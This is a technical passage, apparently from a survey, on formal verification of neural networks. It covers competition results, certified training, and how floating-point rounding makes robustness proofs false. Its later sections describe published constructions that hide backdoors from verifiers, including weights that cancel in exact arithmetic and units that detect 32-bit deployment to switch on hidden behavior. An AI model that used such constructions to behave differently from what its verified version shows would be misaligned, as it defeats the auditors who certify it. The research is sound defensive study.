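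‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖ · ‖x − x′‖

In the two-unit network, each layer can stretch a vector by at most √2, so y changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At the center of the square, (½, ½), y is 1. The corners are about 0.707 away, so y is at least 1 − 2 × 0.707, or about −0.41, everywhere in the square. This bound is slightly better than the one from the relaxation, but it still doesn't prove the property.

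Within a distance of ½ from the center, however, the same calculation proves that y ≥ 0. No larger radius is possible, because y is 0 at (½, 0) and negative just below that point. This is the basic form of a robustness certificate. If the winning score leads a rival by m, and the lead changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the rival cannot overtake it within a distance of m/L. Murray's theorem about rounded networks starts from this inequality and subtracts terms for rounding. Once L is known, each new certificate takes only one run of the network and a division.

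The product of norms is exact in this example, but it can be far too large in general, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100. Twenty layers with norm 2 give a product of about a million, which makes the certified distance too small to be useful. Designers can avoid this by keeping the norm of every layer close to 1 during training, but that restricts what the network can learn.

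### How much current tools can prove

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

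Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, which is encouraging, but a verifier's record does not prove that it is sound.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN also won, solving 2,575 of 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. The two percentages are not a measure of progress, because the participating teams vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and in 2026 they brought in several difficult ones that had been outside it the year before. The breakdown for 2025 is more informative, since the difficulty varies so much between benchmarks:

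| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU, encoded logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
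| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all its instances. Some of VGGNet16's specifications let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most units stable. Transformers contain softmax and multiply unknown quantities together, so their relaxations are looser. The ViT benchmark also excludes instances that a simple method could settle, so its 63% score covers only hard cases.

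Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows the effect of unstable units directly. Its networks are existing ones rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these instances.

The SAT ReLU benchmark contains the kind of instance the hardness proof depends on. Its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution. Three tools solved all 100 instances in 2025, while PyRAT solved 59 and nnenum 44. A good search can succeed on formulas of this size, but these results give no reason to expect the same on much larger ones.

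SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, so nearly half of the main track evidently needs no case splitting. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple was entered in only 17 benchmarks.

### Wrong answers

A wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn. A negative total for a benchmark counts as zero. In 2025, the tool CORA answered 11 of 12 instances correctly on a benchmark about safety in control systems, but its one wrong answer brought its total to −40 points. It therefore scored zero, behind a tool that had solved only three instances.

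The main track in 2026 produced more than 1,100 wrong answers, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool that scored zero points. Its author traced the problem to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and α,β-CROWN one.

Some errors come from methods that were never sound. SobolBox samples many inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it gave one wrong answer in 2025. On the SafeNLP benchmark, the organizers counted 403 of its answers as wrong when they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

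A false proof can also go unnoticed, and it earns ten points if no tool finds a counterexample. When two tools disagree, the organizers accept the counterexample if it checks out and otherwise believe the proof. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers had to be wrong. NNV includes a statistical method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. It still received the highest score on that benchmark under the strict rule for checking counterexamples, but it scored zero under the more tolerant rule, which penalized it for 19 wrong answers.

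For this reason the α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, whose networks have counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false, and the team's own tool found a counterexample to each. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples but reported 12 false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18 as proved. Competition scores therefore reflect a false proof only when a tool or the benchmark designers can find a counterexample. A proof certificate that a separate program can check would be stronger evidence, and the organizers hope to require one eventually.

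### Networks that steer physical systems

Most of these benchmarks concern a single pass through a network. But a network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Another friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such systems. In its 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states, such as ranges of positions and speeds. It encloses all outputs the network could produce for them, then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could reach before the network runs again. It repeats this until the end of the period being checked. Every enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess becomes part of the next starting set. Over many steps, the enclosure can grow too large to be useful, even when every simulated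 run behaves well.

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car has to keep a safe distance for five seconds when the car ahead suddenly slows down. Its controller has five layers of 20 neurons. All four tools proved the property, the slowest in 3.2 seconds. In the harder quadrotor benchmark, a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring a small drone to a target altitude and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only with each starting range reduced to a hundredth of its width.

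Closed-loop proofs are useful because they cover the outcome of a network's advice, which a property of one network's scores cannot do. In VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, nine networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder during ten one-second steps. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is already descending. The tools proved the property for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5 feet per second, the property holds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the allowed accelerations, but fails if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closest together. The tools checked these two fixed strategies separately, which is easier than covering every sequence of choices.

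The result also depends on how the verifier models the system. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time. The fourth, immrax, found a violation, but it models the network as updating its output continuously, while the benchmark calls for an update every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct because they are about different systems.

The controllers in ARCH-COMP are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues write that the set of solved instances hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became faster. No tool fully solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, whose specification is nonlinear because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA could verify the controller that balances a pole on a cart only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its original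 width.

### Training networks for verification

One ARCH-COMP benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The designers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of states, so that its weights had to work for every state in a set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Much of the difficulty of verifying a network thus depends on how it was trained, so designers can reduce it.

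Certified training applies the same idea to classifiers. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct answers. The interval version calculates the worst scores that could result from changing the input by up to ε, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. It then lowers the loss for those scores. Interval propagation suits this because it takes little compute and has usable gradients.

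The drawback is that the training penalizes loose bounds as well as real faults. Suppose the last layer of the two-unit network computes y = h₁ − w·h₂, where w is a trainable weight. Intervals give y ≥ −w. To improve this bound, training would push w towards 0, although the network already satisfies y ≥ 0 when w is 1. This would remove a useful feature only because interval bounds are too loose to prove it harmless. A common compromise, MTL-IBP, combines the interval loss with the loss on damaging inputs found by an ordinary search.

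Konstantin Kaulen used this method to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. The certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these results, where the allowed change applies to every color value of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255:

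| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

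Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the weaker guarantee lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points. The stronger guarantee covers changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, which are still hard for a person to see. It lowers accuracy by almost forty points, and the verifier can then certify only about a third of the images.

Verification also takes computing time. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. For CIFAR-10 with a change of 2 steps, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. If all the unresolved images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, with a lower certified accuracy only because it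 is harder to verify.

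## How rounding can make a proof false of the running network

The bounds in the previous section were exact, but real verifiers compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, and the networks they verify run in floating-point arithmetic too. Rounding can therefore make a verifier's result false of the running network in two ways. The verifier's rounding errors may lead it to declare a property proved that is false even in exact arithmetic. Or the verifier may correctly prove a property of the exact function, but the running program may violate it because of rounding.

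The two-unit network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), also shows the second fault. In exact arithmetic, y equals 2x₂ whenever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ 2x₂ is provable there. But in 32-bit arithmetic with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2⁻²⁶ (about 0.000000015), the sum and the difference both round to 1, so the program returns 0, which is less than 2x₂. The property y ≥ 0 still holds for x₂ ≥ 0, because x₁ + x₂ is then never smaller than x₁ − x₂, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Both properties hold with no margin in exact arithmetic, and their real-arithmetic proofs don't show which one will fail when the program runs.

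Rounding can break even very simple properties. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that its 32-bit version sometimes does. For example, the computed value is exactly 1 at x = 16,777,216 and about 0.99999988 at the next number in the format, 16,777,218, because the program rounds 1 + x down in the first case and up in the second.

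### A verifier that rounds

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed a network to exploit the first fault. Their main target was MIPVerify, a verifier that translates a ReLU network into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a general-purpose solver. MIPVerify is complete in theory, but the solvers use 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which has 53-bit significands and so cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³.

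In its simplest form, the network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

a = ReLU(x − ½),  b = ReLU(1 − 3a),  c = ReLU(ωb − ω + 1)

y₁ = c,  y₂ = ReLU(1 − 2c)

where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. If x is at most ½, then a is 0, b is 1 and c is ω − ω + 1 = 1, so the first class wins by 1 to 0. Just above ½, b drops below 1, and multiplying the difference by ω pushes the number entering c far below zero. Then c is 0 and the second class wins.

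When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and correctly gets c = 1 for small x. But a solver may rearrange the sum and calculate ω + 1 − ω, which rounds to 0 because the 1 is too small to change ω. In the solver's calculation, c is then 0 everywhere, so the network appears to choose the second class for every input.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether the network's answer at x = 0.75 changes anywhere in the input range. They tried 500 slopes in place of −3 and 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, each with three solvers. MIPVerify wrongly reported the network as robust every time, although the running program correctly assigns half of the input range to the other class.

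A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. Twenty weights of about 6.5, or fifty of about 2.1, have the same product. With ω = 2⁵⁴, between 92% and 99% of these networks fooled all three solvers, depending on the slope and the number of layers, and with larger values of ω all of them did.

They then used the construction as a switch for a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input pattern, in a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its predicted digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary accuracy tests don't trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify checked whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could make the network misclassify each test image. It reported that this was possible for 4.38% of the images,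 the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. The correct figure is 100%, because brightening the top left pixel by 0.1 always triggers the backdoor.

In less systematic tests of other verifiers, Neurify declared all 1,000 images it tested safe, and nnenum declared 180 of 980 safe and reached no result on the rest. RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with a mixed-integer solver, wrongly declared 33 of 980 safe. ReluVal could process only the simple network, where it found the counterexample. Two ordinary search programs, which look for misclassified inputs without proving anything, did better than most of the verifiers. One exposed the backdoor on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%, but both missed it when the trigger was more complicated.

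A verifier can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot tested verifiers on nine instances from the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode logical formulas. They turned off the counterexample searches that verifiers usually run first, since these can hide a proof method's errors by finding a violation before it runs. Without these searches, α,β-CROWN on an ordinary processor and PyRAT on a graphics processor each reported two false properties as proved. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, but there it used special settings that combined such searches with a mixed-integer solver. Its two errors appeared when it used its default branch-and-bound algorithm.

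Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. This is plausible because in networks like the one in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof, a satisfying assignment only just reaches the target value, so even a small rounding error can make it miss. But nine instances are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

### Searching at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, didn't tamper with the network in their main experiment. They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, with an established method for making networks robust. Then they looked for images that would contradict MIPVerify's claims, in three steps:

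1. Darken a certified test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change to this image that brings the winning score closest to a rival's.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, without leaving the certified region, until the running program chooses a different class.

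The third step works because rounding errors vary erratically with the input. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth, without turning any ReLU unit on or off. In exact arithmetic, the scores would have changed linearly with the pixel's value, but the computed scores jumped up and down.

They tried 32 images from each data set on five implementations of the same network, all from the software library PyTorch. Of these 320 attempts, 82 produced a counterexample:

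| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and half of the attempts on it succeeded. In 18 of the 82 successful cases, the program already misclassified the image from the second step, so no random changes were needed. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures to verifier timeouts and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the program's.

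These counterexamples do not show whether the verifier or the program is at fault, because neither computes the exact function. The solver inside MIPVerify rounds in 64-bit arithmetic, and the program rounds in 32-bit arithmetic.

Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the 32 darkened ones, so the search had no certificates to refute. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the weights as well. They chose a unit's bias so that, in exact arithmetic, the unit's input never rises above zero. CROWN merges the layers before this unit into one and proves that the unit is always off. The program calculates the layers one at a time and rounds differently, so the unit turns on for some inputs. The rival score is only 10⁻⁷, and a rounding error is enough to exceed it. The attack worked on all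 five implementations.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Suppose we repair the verifier so that it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Its intervals then always contain the exact output, a property that Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity call theoretical soundness. They argued in 2025 that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, which requires the intervals to contain every output the deployed program can produce.

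Their argument rests on the order of addition. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example that adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic:

| Order | Computed result | Exact sum | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 only |

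The tie rule rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ in this format, just as it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. A program that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore rounds down twice and returns 2⁵³. If it adds the ones first, it returns 2⁵³ + 2 without any rounding. A verifier that adds the ones first obtains an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2. That interval is correct for the exact sum, but it excludes the 2⁵³ that the left-to-right program returns.

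The program's value cannot fall outside the verifier's interval when both perform the same operations in the same format and order, because at every step the result of rounding to nearest lies between the results of rounding down and rounding up. The error comes from a mismatch between the two computations, and a more accurate verifier does not remove it. A verifier that calculated with exact fractions would also give 2⁵³ + 2 as the only possible sum.

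An attacker can use such a mismatch to make the deployed network behave differently from the verified one. To detect precision, Szász uses the sum s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A unit then computes ReLU(1 − s). A verifier that uses exact arithmetic, or 64-bit arithmetic with careful outward rounding, proves that this unit always outputs 0. In a 32-bit deployment the unit outputs 1, and later layers can use that signal to turn on a second behavior. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 can similarly be used to detect the order of addition, for instance to distinguish an ordinary processor from a GPU.

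Networks with these detectors misled every verifier that Szász and his co-authors tested. In the attack on MIPVerify, the solver's result was wrong even for the exact function. Here the verifier's theorem can be true of the exact function, because in exact arithmetic the switch is always off and the hidden behavior never occurs, but that behavior does occur in the deployed program.

They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation, partly because the order of addition may not be available to the verifier. Zombori and colleagues had already noted that parallel hardware can group a single sum in exponentially many ways, and that a reliable verifier must cover all of them. Three numbers can be added in pairs in only the three ways shown in the table, if a + b and b + a count as the same. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, and a hundred in more than 10¹⁸⁴. A unit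 in an image classifier often adds hundreds of numbers.

Another reason is that rounding destroys the linear pieces that make exact verification of ReLU networks manageable. It turns every addition and multiplication into a step function with an enormous number of tiny steps, so a linear program no longer describes the result exactly.

Both reasons concern exact answers about the rounded network. A verifier that can bound the error for all orders at once doesn't have to examine each one, although a looser bound proves fewer properties.

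### One network, many programs

A file of weights does not specify the order in which numbers are added. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. A GPU splits such sums into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries contain many kernels, small GPU programs, for the same multiplication. The library selects a kernel according to the chip and the shape of the matrices, and each kernel may group the sums differently.

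Chips also differ in their arithmetic. Tensor cores, the matrix multiplication units in Nvidia's GPUs, cut off digits during addition instead of rounding to nearest, and the details vary between generations. They often process 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32, which stores 10 bits of each input's significand instead of 23, so the largest relative error in an input is about 8,000 times the usual unit roundoff of 2⁻²⁴. A programmer who has not turned TF32 off may believe that the network runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that assumes the usual unit roundoff does not cover a program that uses TF32.

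*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its neural network library, as saying that no routine is guaranteed to produce identical bits on different chip architectures. Ordinary processors have a similar problem, because the number of sums they calculate at once varies by processor model, and the software chooses which code to run when it starts.

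The output can even depend on other people's inputs. Online services process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the shape of the matrices. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how this changes the number of rows a kernel handles at once, which changes the order of addition. The specifications discussed so far assume that a network's output depends only on its own input, which is false on such a service.

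In *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues measured these effects in six text-to-image models on three types of GPU. They fixed the prompt and the random seed, then generated each image once alone and once in a batch. Batching changed nearly every image in most configurations. These differences were not random, because repeating a run exactly always produced the same image, bit for bit.

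The size of the change varied widely between models. With SDXL, the average color value moved by about 2 steps on a scale of 255. With Emu3.5, none of 100 batched images matched its counterpart, and the average similarity score was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. In most cases the batched image was different but equally good. Batching did not change HiDream-O1's images in two of the three number formats tested. For Janus-Pro-7B, switching from one GPU type to another changed the images about as much as batching did.

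These results show how far small rounding differences can spread, but they don't apply directly to the classifiers that verifiers usually check. The image generators use formats such as bf16, where rounding a result can change it by up to 0.4%. They also run for dozens or hundreds of steps, each starting from the previous step's result. A classifier in 32-bit arithmetic has much smaller rounding errors and runs only once per input.

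*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes cases in which a model assigns the same input to different classes depending only on the GPU it runs on. Some GPU programs also add partial sums in whatever order the parallel threads finish, so repeated runs on a single GPU can differ slightly, as Yao, Su and colleagues note in *TAO* (2026).

### How often this happens in ordinary networks

It is fair to call the backdoored networks in these studies sabotaged, because training does not produce a pair of weights near 2⁵⁴ that cancel exactly. But in Jia and Rinard's main experiment, training produced the weights in the usual way and only the inputs were unusual. They moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would certify before attacking it, so their 82 successes in 320 attempts are not an error rate for ordinary images.

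Searches that start from ordinary test images find far fewer counterexamples. Murray searched three normally trained 32-bit classifiers for test images whose certificates were false because of rounding, and found none at the standard distances. Specially constructed inputs did have counterexamples, at distances of about two millionths or less.

Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight in the MNIST classifier without the backdoor by up to one part in a million, which is more than ten times the unit roundoff in 32-bit arithmetic. MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the share of images that MIPVerify classified as vulnerable fell from 4.38% to 4.37%. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not vary the order of addition, but it suggests that very few verdicts on this network depended on tiny numerical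 differences.

Rounding errors in larger networks are also well below the worst case. Yao and colleagues ran four models on four types of GPU in 32-bit arithmetic and compared the results of individual operations. In transformers, the differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds on rounding error. They also simulated an attacker who alters intermediate results by as much as these bounds permit. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, at most 2.4% of such attacks succeeded.

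Rounding very rarely changes a verdict for an ordinary 32-bit classifier and an ordinary image, so a company that trained its own network and wants to know roughly how robust it is can largely ignore the problem. A regulator who receives a network from an untrusted supplier has to account for rounding, because the supplier may have designed the weights and may also control the machine that runs the network. Properties that hold with no margin are risky even without an attacker, as the SAT ReLU errors suggest.

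A safety margin can support a proof only if someone has established how large the rounding errors in that network can become. Jia and Rinard therefore reject as a guarantee the practice of proving robustness for pixel changes of, say, 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. In some networks, the gap between the claimed distance and the true one may be much larger than that margin. A fixed threshold for the scores fails too, because a network can multiply its scores, and the rounding errors in them, by any factor.

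## Proving properties of the floating-point computation itself

Rounding is deterministic. Once we fix the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations, every addition and multiplication has exactly one result, so the running network is a mathematical function from one finite set to another. We can also prove theorems about rounded arithmetic. For example, if two positive floating-point numbers differ by at most a factor of two, the computer subtracts them exactly. Both numbers are multiples of the spacing between floating-point numbers near the smaller one, so their difference is too. Since the difference is no larger than the smaller number, it needs no more digits than the format has.

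If a function has a single 32-bit input, an ordinary computer can test all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible bit patterns in minutes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* uses this kind of exhaustive testing to find the correct answers to its benchmark problems about activation functions. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for images, because even 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of gray allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images. Proofs about larger networks either bound the total rounding error or build the rounding into the problem that the verifier solves.

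### The error of a long sum

Most of the work in a network consists of dot products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Each multiplication changes its result by a factor 1 + δ, where δ is at most the unit roundoff u in size, and so does each addition. Whatever the order of addition, a single term passes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions. Barring underflow and overflow, the computed result is therefore

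w₁x₁(1 + θ₁) + w₂x₂(1 + θ₂) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + θₙ)

where each 1 + θ is a product of at most n factors between 1 − u and 1 + u. Because 1 + t ≤ eᵗ for every real t, such a product is at most (1 + u)ⁿ ≤ eⁿᵘ ≤ 1/(1 − nu), as long as nu is less than 1. Subtracting 1 gives the standard bound

|θ| ≤ γₙ = nu/(1 − nu)

The total error is at most γₙ times the sum of the sizes of the terms. For a thousand terms, the bound depends heavily on the format:

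| Format | u | nu for n = 1000 | γₙ for n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16-bit | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 3.9 | undefined |

Bfloat16 has the exponent range of the 32-bit format but only eight significant binary digits. Murray avoids the undefined case by using (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 directly, which gives about 0.63 for the 16-bit format and 48 for bfloat16. An error bound of 48 times the combined size of the terms is too loose to be useful. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the true errors much smaller. Murray's theory does not yet cover this mixed arithmetic.

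The bound depends on the sizes of the terms, not the size of their sum. In the example 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216, the sizes of the terms add up to about 33.6 million and γ₃ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound allows an error of about 6. The actual error is only 1, but it makes the computed result 0 instead of 1.

One calculation gives an error bound that holds for every order of addition, so verification doesn't require knowing which order the hardware uses. Programs that don't compute this sum of products directly, such as Winograd convolution, which combines inputs before multiplying them, need a separate error analysis.

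### Moving the error into the weights

Rounding errors in a sum have the same effect as small changes in its weights, because wᵢxᵢ(1 + θᵢ) is the exact product of xᵢ and the slightly different weight wᵢ(1 + θᵢ). *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole networks, proving that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. With ReLU activations, which add no rounding error, each weight in a layer with n inputs (including the bias) changes by at most a fraction γₙ of its size.

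This connects rounding to the proofs about ranges of weights. As calculated earlier, if every parameter of Bollig's maximum network changes by at most r, the output stays within 11r + 9r² of the true maximum for inputs between 0 and 1. The largest layer has three inputs and a bias, so we can set r = γ₄, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic. The program therefore returns a number within 0.0000027 of the larger input, for every pair of 32-bit inputs between 0 and 1 and every order of addition. The altered weights may differ from one input to the next, but the earlier bound holds for every network in the box. Underflow adds no error here, because multiplying by 1, −1 or 0 is exact and adding floating-point numbers never introduces underflow error.

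Smooth activation functions add rounding errors. To account for them, Beuzeville and colleagues replace n with n + ℓ/κ, where ℓu is the largest relative error in computing the function and κ is its sensitivity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by one percent. They found ℓ = 2 for tanh in their software. Where tanh flattens out near 1 or −1, κ approaches zero and the bound becomes enormous, because only a large change in the weights could move a nearly flat function by even a tiny amount. The output can still be accurate when the bound is this large.

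The bound γₙ also assumes that all errors have the same sign. If errors average zero and earlier ones don't help predict later ones, they tend to cancel, and the bound grows with about √n instead of n. Beuzeville and colleagues show that the relative error then stays below roughly λ√n·u with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−λ²/2), for any λ. With λ = 6, the chance of exceeding this bound is at most 3 in 100 million for a single term, or about 3% for a network with a million weights. For a thousand terms in 16-bit arithmetic, this lowers the bound from 0.95 to about 0.1. If the weights also average zero, the bound hardly depends on n, which may help explain why very large networks work in low precision.

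Some hardware rounds up or down at random so that the assumption holds. Ordinary rounding makes the same error every time, so the assumption is then only a model, though a reasonable one for estimating the error on a typical input. But a robustness proof has to cover the worst input in a region, and someone who designs the weights can make the errors add up. Beuzeville and colleagues use λ = 1 in their experiments, where the formula's lower bound on the probability is negative, so their error bounds are estimates, not guarantees.

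### Robustness certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's work started from a certifier he had built with two colleagues. It calculates Lipschitz bounds in exact fractions, and a machine-checked proof shows that it is correct for a network that doesn't round. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how much an output can change, so the overestimate might have been large enough to cover the rounding errors of the running network.

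It does not, as Murray showed by constructing counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic. The distances at which they occur depend on the format's precision. He also found counterexamples at distances of about 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic and below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic.

Murray changed the networks to get false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard distances. In the MNIST classifier, he added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output biases to cancel this in exact arithmetic. 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors in the scores grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the old certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes led to 204 false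 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of all certificates there. The true counts may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

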